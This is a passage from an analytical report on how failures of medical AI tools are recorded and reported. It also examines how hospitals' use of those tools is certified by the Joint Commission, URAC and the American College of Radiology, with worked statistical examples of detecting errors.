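The true share involving AI could be higher or lower. Many of the 1,401 reports may concern flat batteries or broken cables, and some of the 115 may describe ordinary software faults such as a frozen screen. But if an AI failure makes an instrument appear in the wrong place, the surgeon may blame the instrument, and her report would not be among the 115. The FDA acknowledges that its list of AI devices is incomplete, so the count also omits any reports on AI devices missing from that list.

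One report alleged that Sonio Detect, a program that helps analyse fetal ultrasound scans, was mislabelling body parts. The report mentioned no harm to a patient, and Samsung Medison, which owns the product, said the report did not indicate a safety issue. To decide who was right, a reviewer would need the scans and to know roughly how often the labels were wrong. The program would be useless if it made an error in one of every ten scans, but if it made one in every 10,000, it might be more accurate than a tired sonographer.

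### Sixteen missed heartbeats, or one

Medtronic makes heart monitors that doctors implant under the skin to record abnormal rhythms. The company uses AI to reduce false alerts, and acknowledges in its product literature that the AI can misclassify a real abnormal rhythm or pause. According to Tuoi Tre News, the FDA received at least 16 reports that these monitors had failed to recognise such events, and none of the reports mentioned an injury.

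Medtronic told Reuters that it had reviewed all 16 and found that the device had missed only one event. The company attributed some of the others to how data were displayed and had told the FDA that some resulted from "user confusion". It declined to explain fully what had happened in each case.

The company may well be right, since its engineers have the recordings and a clinician can easily misread an unfamiliar screen. But a doctor who misses a dangerous pause because of a display fault is no better off than one whose monitor failed to detect the pause. "User confusion" can also be a design fault, which is why the FDA asks for usability tests before a device goes on sale.

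To check the review, an outsider would need the original heart recording for each of the 16 episodes, the software version and settings, Medtronic's definition of a missed event, and a log showing separately what the monitor detected, what the AI discarded and what appeared on the doctor's screen. Two or three independent cardiologists could then read the recordings, mixed with others in which nobody had reported a problem, without knowing the company's verdict. If they found six missed events instead of one, the log would show whether the monitor, the AI or the screen was responsible.

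Even a perfect review of these cases would not show how often the AI discards real events. A false alert reaches a doctor, who can complain about it, but a missed event is usually discovered only if the patient faints or somebody looks through the raw recording. The outsider would also want a random sample of the episodes that the AI discarded. If cardiologists read 3,000 of them and found no real event, the rule of three would put the 95% upper limit on the share of real events at 1 in 1,000. If the AI discarded 100,000 episodes a year, up to 100 of them could still be real.

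### What a useful record contains

The unanswered questions about TruDi and Medtronic show what an incident record needs. The software version would show whether location errors began with a particular update. An engineer could rerun the case with the input, which for TruDi is the scan and the tracking data. The record should keep the AI's output separate from what the clinician saw, because a correct output can reach the screen late or in the wrong form. It should also state what the clinician did next. Ralph's lawyer told the court that the surgeon's records showed he "had no idea he was anywhere near the carotid artery". The screen may have been wrong, or the surgeon may have misread a correct one, and only a saved image of the screen could settle which.

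The record then needs the outcome, including near misses, where somebody caught the error in time. Near misses are valuable because they are more common than injuries. If a fault injures one person a year and produces 30 near misses for each injury, a hospital group that records near misses will have an entry about every 12 days, while one that records only injuries may wait a year for its first. Finally, someone has to count how many times staff used the system so that reviewers can calculate a rate.

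The table shows an invented record for a navigation system and where each item would go in a report to the FDA.

| Field | Invented entry | In a report to the FDA |
|---|---|---|
| Software version | 4.1.2, installed nine days earlier | No box of its own; there are boxes for model, serial and lot numbers |
| Input | Scan and tracking data saved | Only if the reporter describes it |
| AI output | Path passing 6 mm from the artery | Only if the reporter describes it |
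| What the clinician saw | Screen image saved; tip shown 5 mm too far forward | Only if the reporter describes it |
| What the clinician did | Saw bone through the endoscope and stopped | Only if the reporter describes it |
| Outcome | No injury; operation 20 minutes longer | Boxes for death, hospital stay and other serious outcomes |
| Near misses | Third this year | Manufacturers must report dangerous malfunctions; hospitals may |
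| Number of uses | 412 operations this year | Not asked for |

The form works reasonably well for a broken catheter, which a hospital can return to the manufacturer with its lot number. Software is harder to examine afterwards because the evidence may be gone before anyone knows it matters. In its April 2026 MedSun newsletter, the FDA (2026) published a report about a patient who developed a deep burn after lying on a warming device during more than nine hours of surgery. Staff learned of the burn two days later. The hospital sent both of its warmers to the manufacturer, which found no fault, but the device had no internal memory, so nobody could check the settings used during the operation. An AI system can save such data automatically if someone has decided beforehand what to save and for how long.

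Public collections of AI failures contain even less detail. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1436* (2026) covers Ralph's operation. The database's editors created the entry from a single news report almost four years after the surgery. The entry names the companies and the alleged harm but gives no software version or record of what was on the screen. It helps people find the case but doesn't contain enough detail for them to investigate it.

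### ECRI asks for AI errors

ECRI, an American non-profit that tests medical devices, has collected reports of device problems since 1972. In August 2026 it extended its reporting network to errors by AI tools, including tools that are not legally medical devices. Hospitals and clinicians can report a wrong output even if somebody caught it before it reached a patient. For example, they could report that an AI scribe left out an allergy, an error that might never appear in the FDA's database.

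ECRI's staff investigate each report and tell the sender what they find. This is a better way to get missing details than adding boxes to a form, because an investigator can ask which version was running and whether the hospital still has the input. When ECRI identifies a risk, it issues a public warning or informs manufacturers, hospitals and regulators. Its announcement doesn't specify the minimum a report must contain. Reporting is also voluntary, so ECRI will receive more reports from hospitals that look for errors, and it won't know how often other hospitals use the same product.

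In November ECRI's chief executive, Marcus Schabacker, said that AI reports had begun to arrive and that the FDA had contracted ECRI to help develop a way of evaluating AI devices in everyday use, according to Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026). ECRI was looking for hospitals to take part, but Schabacker gave no timetable. Hospitals that measured performance over time as well as reporting failures could supply the number of uses, which the FDA's reports lack.

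### An empty log

An empty incident log, like the triage trial with no recorded failures, may mean that a system is safe or that nobody noticed it failing. An entry appears only if someone notices a problem, suspects the AI, knows where to report it and takes the time to do so.

Suppose the triage tool sends 24 patients a year to the waiting room who should have seen a doctor at once. Staff notice half of these mistakes, suspect the tool in a quarter of the cases they notice, and report a third of the cases in which they suspect it. Each mistake then has a 1 in 24 chance of being logged, and the chance that a hospital's log is empty after a year is (23/24)^24, or 36%. Most hospitals with any entries would have only one or two.

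ECRI's survey suggests many hospitals are unsure what their AI is doing. Of 124 respondents, most of them responsible for quality, safety, risk or compliance, 31% had seen an AI output in the past year that they believed was wrong or misleading, 34% had not, and 35% didn't know. Nine per cent said an AI error had reached a patient or affected a decision about care. The sample is small, and people who answer ECRI's surveys may be unusually interested in safety. Their likely interest in safety makes the 35% more worrying, because a hospital would expect these people to know.

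Brady's *Why AI scribes are a malpractice risk, according to experts* (2026) reports that mistakes by AI scribes can be especially hard to detect. Staff who do notice a mistake may not report it. 24x7's *AI in Diagnosis, Rural Care Gaps, Preventable Diseases* describes ECRI's concern that a culture of blame discourages health workers from reporting.

A reviewer can look for signs that the log would have recorded a failure. Minor entries are reassuring, because staff who report a misspelt drug name would probably report a missing one. She can also search for failures without relying on reports. At the triage hospital, she could list every patient who went to the waiting room and needed intensive care within 24 hours, then check whether the tool had flagged them. If that search finds five missed patients and the log contains none, the lack of log entries was not evidence of safety. Finding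 no missed patients among several hundred urgent ones would be much better evidence of safety than an empty log.

Somebody also needs the power to act on the log. Schabacker advises hospitals to decide in advance who can override a system, suspend it across a unit and allow it back into use. For example, a surgeon who saw TruDi showing a curette in the wrong position could stop her own operation, but the surgeon in the next room might keep using the same version.

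### Why hospitals keep records to themselves

Hospitals that keep good records often have legal reasons not to share them, and the one they cite most readily is patient privacy. But the privacy law HIPAA lets a hospital give patient information to the FDA or a manufacturer to report a problem with a device. Privacy is a stronger reason not to give full records to a journalist or put them in a public database. Removing the patient's name from a navigation system's records may not be enough to prevent identification, because software can reconstruct a recognisable face from a scan of the head.

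Lawsuits are a bigger worry, because an incident report that describes a mistake could help a patient's lawyer. Congress tried to reduce this fear in 2005 by protecting information that hospitals send to a patient safety organisation, a body that collects and analyses reports in confidence. Courts generally can't order a hospital to disclose that material, although the protection doesn't cover the patient's own medical record. ECRI runs one of these organisations, which has gathered more than 8 million reports. The protection probably makes reports franker, but it also prevents outsiders from reading them, and a hospital's lawyers may advise against sending the same analysis anywhere else.

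AI makes it less clear who would be liable. *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026) describes a brief in which the American Medical Association assigns separate responsibilities to physicians, developers and health care organisations. The same incident record can help one of them and harm another. For example, the developer benefits if the record shows that a surgeon ignored a correct warning, and the surgeon may benefit if it shows that the hospital had known about a fault for months. Some contracts also restrict what a hospital may disclose about the supplier's software.

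These are reasonable grounds for withholding a full account of an operation, but not for withholding everything. Hospitals could publish the software version, the type of error and the number of uses without identifying patients or blaming anyone. If every hospital with a TruDi system had published only those three items each year, outsiders could have calculated the rate of reported errors for each version. They couldn't have said what caused the strokes, but they would have known whether reported location errors became more common per operation after the AI was added.

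## Certifying the hospital: the Joint Commission, other accreditors and private testing laboratories

A hospital may show an accreditor incident records that it won't publish. In June 2026 the Joint Commission, an independent non-profit body that accredits American hospitals, launched a voluntary certification called Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare. Its reviewers look at how an organisation chooses, monitors and explains its AI tools. They don't validate or certify the tools, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Joint Commission launches voluntary AI certification program for healthcare organizations*.

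They also do not judge whether a particular use of AI is appropriate, as the law firm Hooper Lundy & Bookman points out. The hospital in the triage example could therefore earn the certificate even if its tool missed one urgent patient in five, as long as it had sound arrangements for detecting the problem and deciding how to respond. Those arrangements are worth certifying, but a patient who sees the certificate in the lobby may well think somebody has tested the software.

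The programme is aimed at hospitals and health systems, including critical access hospitals (Medicare's term for certain small rural hospitals). Fierce Healthcare reports that any health care organisation may apply, even without Joint Commission accreditation. Most American hospitals use the Commission's general accreditation to qualify for Medicare payments, but they lose nothing by not seeking the AI certificate. The hospitals with the weakest oversight are probably the least likely to apply.

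### From guidance to certificate

The certification grew out of guidance that the Joint Commission wrote with the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), which brings together health care providers, technology companies and patient groups. *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare (RUAIH)*, published in September 2025, has seven elements: governance, privacy and transparency, data security, quality monitoring, safety event reporting, risk and bias assessment, and training. It covers billing and scheduling software as well as clinical tools.

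Some of the recommendations are specific. Before buying a tool, a hospital should ask the supplier how it tested the tool for its intended use, how it looked for bias, and whether it would validate the tool on a sample resembling the hospital's patients. Contracts should let the hospital audit what a supplier does with patient data. Suppliers and the staff who monitor a tool should have a way to tell each other about updates, since an update may call for an unplanned check. Others are looser, and many carry a qualifier such as "when possible" or "as appropriate".

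CHAI turned the guidance into eight playbooks, with help from more than 100 health care organisations, and released them a few days before the certification began. They cover subjects such as risk assessment, managing outside suppliers and what to do at each stage of a tool's life. Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification* lists the certification's five areas as governance; data management; risk and bias reduction; monitoring and validation; and transparency, education and training.

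Safety reporting was a separate element of the guidance but is not a separate area of the certification, though reviewers may cover it under monitoring. The guidance recommended that hospitals report AI-related events confidentially to an independent organisation, with the hospital's identity hidden, and defended voluntary reporting as a way to avoid a "stifling regulatory burden". Hospitals would probably report more frankly on those terms, but outsiders would still be unable to find out how often a particular hospital's tools had failed.

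### What the reviewers look for

Ken Grubbs, who runs accreditation and certification at the Joint Commission, told Healthcare Dive in June that to meet the requirements an organisation needs some kind of registry of the AI products it uses, a way to track changes to them, and the monitoring that any safety programme would involve. William Walders, the commission's chief digital officer, added that staff need training specific to their role and to the particular use of AI.

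Both stressed that the standards leave the details to the hospital. The Commission considered specifying who should sit on the governing committee but decided against it because in a very small hospital the chief operating officer may also repair the boiler. Hospitals also decide which products need oversight. Walders, for example, said he would leave out a laundry washing machine that contains AI but would probably include a CT scanner.

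Under the 2025 guidance, hospitals should check tools more often if they inform clinical decisions, while tools that "simply help with administrative or documentation tasks" need only periodic checks. Some tools are hard to place in either group. An AI scribe is a documentation tool, but one that leaves out a penicillin allergy can endanger a patient's life. A hospital that sorted its tools by label would check the scribe too rarely, so a reviewer should ask how the hospital decided which tools were low risk and what could happen if each one failed.

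The Commission's older certification, on the use of health data, shows roughly what a review involves. The agenda in slides from the Joint Commission (2024) includes the oversight structure, the validation of algorithms, security monitoring and the personnel files of staff responsible for data security, and ends with a discussion of what needs improvement. An AI review run this way would rely heavily on documents and interviews.

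Because the AI standards don't prescribe a form of evidence, the table gives examples of documents the imagined hospital might offer for its triage tool and scribe. The last column lists what would make each document more convincing.

| Area | Evidence the hospital could show | What a reviewer should look for in it |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | Committee minutes approving the triage tool; a report to the hospital's board | A tool that the committee rejected or delayed; the name of the person who can switch a tool off |
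| Data management | A contract limiting what the scribe's supplier may do with recordings; access logs | A sign that somebody has read the logs or used the right to audit |
| Risk and bias reduction | The supplier's model card; local test results by age group | Enough urgent patients aged 75 or older to detect a problem |
| Monitoring and validation | An inventory with version numbers; a quarterly count of urgent patients the tool missed | A check after the latest update; what staff did after a bad quarter |
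| Transparency, education and training | Training records for each role; a leaflet telling patients about the scribe | A test of whether nurses know that a missing flag does not mean a patient can wait |

In July, Hackensack Meridian Health (2026), the largest health system in New Jersey, became the first to earn the certificate. In its announcement, it described a formal governance structure, continuing evaluation of its tools and training for each role. It did not list the tools, give any performance figures or mention anything the reviewers wanted changed. Patients can ask their care team how AI supports their care, but they can't judge from the announcement whether a particular tool works.

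### Choosing which tools to examine

A large hospital may have dozens of AI tools, too many for a reviewer to examine during one visit. Suppose the inventory lists 40 and the hospital has never tested eight of them on its own patients. If the hospital picks five for the reviewer to examine, it will naturally offer its best-documented ones. If she picks five at random, the chance that all five come from the 32 tested tools is

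(32 × 31 × 30 × 29 × 28) / (40 × 39 × 38 × 37 × 36) ≈ 0.31

She would therefore find at least one untested tool 69% of the time. She could do better by choosing the tools that could do the most harm. She could trace each one from the committee's approval through the local test and the latest update to the most recent monitoring report, then ask a night-shift nurse what she does when the tool is wrong.

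None of this works for a tool that isn't on the inventory. Hospitals often get AI as a new feature in software they already own, so nobody may have thought of it as a purchase. The reviewer can compare the inventory with invoices and the list of features switched on in the electronic record. She would learn more about the hospital's oversight from finding two unlisted tools than from spending another hour reading the committee's minutes.

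### URAC accredits developers as well

URAC, another American accreditor, started an AI programme before the Joint Commission did. It covers risk management, business management and performance monitoring, with separate modules for users and developers of AI, according to Fierce Healthcare's *URAC starts AI accreditation for users and developers of health AI*. The first three organisations to pass were Guidehealth, RediMinds and SandsRx. Guidehealth was accredited as both a user and a developer, according to Healthcare Innovation's *First Organizations Earn URAC’s AI Accreditation*.

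A hospital can't inspect how its supplier controls changes to a model, but an accreditor that visits the supplier could. However, URAC's *Where innovation meets accountability in health care AI* states that accreditation affirms conformance with URAC's process and governance standards and does not certify the safety or effectiveness of an AI system, or compliance with the law.

That disclaimer fits awkwardly with URAC's promotion of the programme. URAC told Fierce Healthcare that the programme would offer a "seal of approval" and a "gold star". Confusion is more likely when a developer is accredited than when a hospital is, because a company with an accredited development process will want to mention it when selling software, and a busy buyer may not read the disclaimer.

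*Why URAC Sees Urgency in Creating an AI Accreditation in Healthcare* (Healthcare Innovation, 2025) reports that the advisory committee that helped develop URAC's standards included people from Aidoc, which makes AI for radiology, and Verily, a health technology company owned by Google's parent. It also included people from a health system, an insurers' trade association and the drug company Pfizer. Consulting developers makes sense because they know which controls are practical, but they also have an interest in standards that their own companies already meet. The committee's membership doesn't show that developers shaped the standards this way. To check, an outsider would want to compare the drafts and see which requirements were dropped.

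### Radiology moves from attestation to review

The American College of Radiology started with a much lighter recognition scheme, ARCH-AI, which it launched in June 2024. Radiology practices worked towards a set of good practices and attested that they complied (American College of Radiology, 2024). Radiology Business later reported in *ACR expands programs to help radiology practices integrate and trust AI* that 22 health systems with 965 facilities had joined. Attestation alone isn't external assurance, because the organisation is making the claim about itself.

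On December 1, 2026 the College announced a formal accreditation programme, which will begin with 10 pilot sites in early 2027. Imaging Technology News' *ACR Creates Radiology Facility AI Accreditation Program* (2026) reports that it will assess governance, security and privacy, technical integration, local acceptance testing, staff training and continuous monitoring. The programme will also cover some AI that the FDA does not regulate as a device.

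The plan dates from at least 2025. Its proponents said then that the programme would need written standards first, as well as enough qualified peer reviewers, according to Radiology Business' *American College of Radiology to launch AI accreditation program*. They also expected the College to retire ARCH-AI once formal accreditation existed. The College's council approved the standards in 2026, as a practice parameter for imaging AI written with the Society for Imaging Informatics in Medicine. Reviewers may be harder to find, since judging a hospital's monitoring data requires knowledge of both radiology and statistics.

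| | Joint Commission | URAC | American College of Radiology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can take part | Hospitals and other health care organisations | Users and developers of health AI | Radiology facilities |
| Status in December 2026 | First certificate in July 2026 | First three organisations accredited | Ten pilot sites due in early 2027 |
| Main subject | Governance and monitoring across the organisation | Risk management, business management and performance monitoring | How a facility selects, tests, monitors and governs imaging AI |
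| Position on products | Does not validate or certify them | Does not certify safety or effectiveness | Assesses the facility's own testing of its tools |

The radiology programme has the best chance of producing evidence about how well tools work, because its subject is narrow. According to the American College of Radiology, the practice parameter advises sites to keep an inventory of tools with their versions and intended uses, run a local acceptance test before deployment, watch for declining performance and define stop rules. A stop rule specifies in advance what result would make the site suspend a tool.

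Suppose a hospital uses AI to flag bleeding in the brain on CT scans. The tool catches 90% of bleeds, and the hospital sees 30 bleeds a month. An update then lowers the tool's sensitivity to 80%. If the stop rule is to suspend the tool after any month with seven or more missed bleeds, the old version would trigger it by chance in 2.6% of months, or about once in three years. The new version would trigger it in 39% of months, so the hospital would take about two and a half months on average to suspend it. By then the tool would have missed seven or eight more bleeds than the old version.

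A stricter rule would catch the fault sooner but cause more false alarms. A reviewer should ask for this calculation without insisting on a particular number, because a hospital that has never done it can't know whether its rule would detect anything. She should also ask whether the hospital checks performance right after an update instead of waiting for the monthly count.

### Comparing the AI with the radiologist's report

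Counting missed bleeds requires knowing which patients had one. The College's registry, Assess-AI, automates this by using a language model to extract the finding from each radiologist's report, then comparing it with the AI tool's output. The registry covers about a dozen uses, including detecting brain bleeds, blood clots in the lung and broken necks. Hospitals can compare their results with those of others using AI for the same purpose, which none of the hospitals in the TruDi case could do with their incident records.

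The method is cheap enough to run on every scan, but the raw figures can mislead. For example, an AI tool might correctly classify 1,000 scans, 50 of which show a bleed. If the language model misreads 2% of the reports, it would label 49 of the 50 bleeds correctly and wrongly label 19 of the other 950 scans as bleeds. The registry would then count 68 bleeds, of which the tool had flagged 49, so the tool's apparent sensitivity would be 72% instead of its true 100%.

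The College addresses this by letting hospitals investigate the disagreements. In this example, a radiologist could read the 20 reports in an afternoon and clear the tool. The overall agreement rate would be a poor substitute for this review, because a tool that never flagged anything would agree with correctly labelled reports on 95% of the scans.

Errors that the radiologist and the tool share are harder to find. If both miss a small bleed, they agree, and nobody looks again. The radiologist may also have seen the tool's result before writing the report, and automation bias would then raise the agreement rate, as it could in Utah's prescription pilot. A hospital could have a second radiologist, who has seen neither result, read a random sample of the scans on which the two agreed. A reviewer from the accreditation programme could reasonably ask for that sample.

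The American College of Radiology also offers a calculator that predicts how a commercial tool would perform at the disease rate in a practice's own population, according to a College update. A small practice can use it before buying a tool to estimate how many of the tool's flags are likely to be false.

### Laboratories that would test the product

None of these programmes certifies products, so a tool that falls outside device law may reach patients without any independent test. To address this, Shah, Halamka and colleagues proposed laboratories that would evaluate models for developers and hospitals that couldn't easily do it themselves. Their paper, *A Nationwide Network of Health AI Assurance Laboratories*, appeared in the medical journal *JAMA* in December 2023. The group included leaders of CHAI and officials from the FDA and the federal health IT office.

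The case for private testing laboratories is clearest for small hospitals, which can take years to see enough sepsis cases to test a model. A laboratory holding records from many hospitals could test the model in days. It could also test competing products on the same patients' records.

Critics objected mainly to who would run the laboratories. The organisations with enough patient records and expertise were mostly large academic hospitals, several of which develop AI or have partnerships with companies that do. Republican members of Congress complained in 2024 that large technology companies and health systems could be judging the products of smaller competitors. CHAI's defenders could reply that almost no other organisations had the data. CHAI's draft certification rules, published that October, would have required laboratories to disclose conflicts of interest with developers.

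Disclosure helps a buyer decide how far to trust a result, but it doesn't remove a laboratory's incentive to please the developer that pays it. The Gujarat pollution trial suggests stronger protections. A central body could assign products to laboratories at random, developers could pay into a common fund, and a second laboratory could repeat one test in ten.

Even with a perfectly independent laboratory, hospitals would still need to do some work themselves, such as setting their own alert thresholds. By September 2025, CHAI and the Joint Commission were emphasizing the hospital's own role rather than laboratory testing. Their guidance states that it is not meant to validate the effectiveness of tools. It leaves hospitals to get test results from suppliers and monitor performance locally, with outside help if they want it.

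Smaller versions of the laboratory idea still exist in radiology. The College helped found the Healthcare AI Challenge, a platform on which radiologists grade models that draft radiology reports. The models work on embargoed data, which makes it harder for a developer to train on the test cases. The graders are potential users of the product, but they have more time to spot an error than a radiologist with 80 scans waiting.

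Any laboratory also has to decide when a changed product needs a new test. Retesting after every small update would be expensive, and letting the developer decide would create a conflict of interest. The laboratory can instead start with a cheaper check, running the old and new versions on the same 2,000 stored cases. If every output is identical, the 95% upper limit on the share of similar cases affected is 0.15% by the rule of three, and the old results probably still apply. If 40 outputs differ, clinicians can examine them and decide whether the product needs a full test. The laboratory should choose the cases and keep them private.

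### What software suppliers had to disclose

A hospital without a laboratory report depends on what the supplier tells it. For AI built into electronic health records, a federal rule known as HTI-1 required developers of government-certified record software to make 31 facts available to users about each predictive tool they supplied. These included the tool's intended use, the uses its developer warned against, the data behind it, how the developer had checked its fairness, any external validation, and the schedule for updates. The rule was finalised in December 2023, and this requirement took effect at the start of 2025.

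The developer reported those facts itself, so they weren't independent evidence. They still covered questions that outsiders had struggled to answer in the Epic case, such as which inputs the model used.

In December 2025 the health department proposed removing these disclosure requirements in a deregulatory package called HTI-5, arguing that they burdened developers without enough benefit. Hospitals can no longer count on software certification to get them this information. The Joint Commission's guidance tells them to request much of it from suppliers, but suppliers are free to refuse. Large health systems can require the same information in their contracts. Rural hospitals buying a standard package have much less bargaining power and are also the least able to test the tool themselves.

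### How many hospitals test their tools

The best national figures on local testing predate all these programmes. *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues, 2025) analysed a 2023 survey of 2,425 hospitals and found that 65% used AI or other predictive models. Of the hospitals that used them, 61% had evaluated models for accuracy on their own data and 44% had evaluated them for bias.

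| Per 100 hospitals | Number |
|---|---|
| Used AI or predictive models | 65 |
| Had tested for accuracy on their own data | 40 |
| Used models without testing for accuracy on their own data | 25 |
| Had tested for bias on their own data | 29 |

These figures probably overstate how thoroughly hospitals test. The hospitals reported their own practices, and a hospital that had tested only one of its 20 models could still say it tested. Hospitals with higher operating margins, and those that built their own models, were more likely to evaluate the models they used. The survey also took place before AI scribes became common, and a scribe's errors, such as omitting an allergy, are harder to count than wrong risk scores.

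If the Joint Commission demanded a full local validation of every tool, the certificate would mean more, but mainly well-funded hospitals would earn it. The flexible standards it chose let poor hospitals take part, but readers of the certificate can't tell how much testing a hospital has done. The Commission could keep the flexibility and publish a few facts with each certificate, such as how many tools the hospital uses and how many it has tested on its own patients.

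### Whether certification makes patients safer

No study has shown that AI certification improves patient safety. The Joint Commission's first certificate is five months old, and the radiology pilot hasn't started. The closest evidence, on ordinary hospital accreditation, is discouraging. *Association between patient outcomes and accreditation in US hospitals* (Lam, Figueroa and colleagues, 2018) used the records of more than four million Medicare patients to compare about 3,300 accredited hospitals with about 1,100 that state inspectors reviewed instead.

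Among patients with common medical conditions, 10.2% died within 30 days of admission to accredited hospitals, compared with 10.6% at unaccredited hospitals. The researchers did not treat this difference as statistically significant. For surgical patients, the death rate was 2.4% in both groups. Readmission rates for medical conditions were slightly lower at accredited hospitals. Hospitals accredited by the Joint Commission did no better than those accredited by its competitors.

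Both groups had some outside review, so this doesn't show that such review is useless. The state inspectors may have been just as effective as the accreditors, or neither may have made much difference. AI oversight also starts from a lower base. Many hospitals had no AI inventory or local testing, and a first inventory may bring more benefit than another revision of an existing hand-washing policy.

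The radiology pilot offers a better way to find out than comparing death rates at certified and uncertified hospitals, because hospitals that volunteer are probably better run already. Researchers could give each of the 10 sites a stream of stored scans processed by a deliberately weakened copy of a tool, away from patient care, and record whether staff noticed within a month. They could do the same at 10 similar sites still waiting to join. If eight of the accredited sites noticed and only three of the others did, a gap at least that large would arise by chance about 7% of the time, so the College would need to repeat the test as more sites joined.
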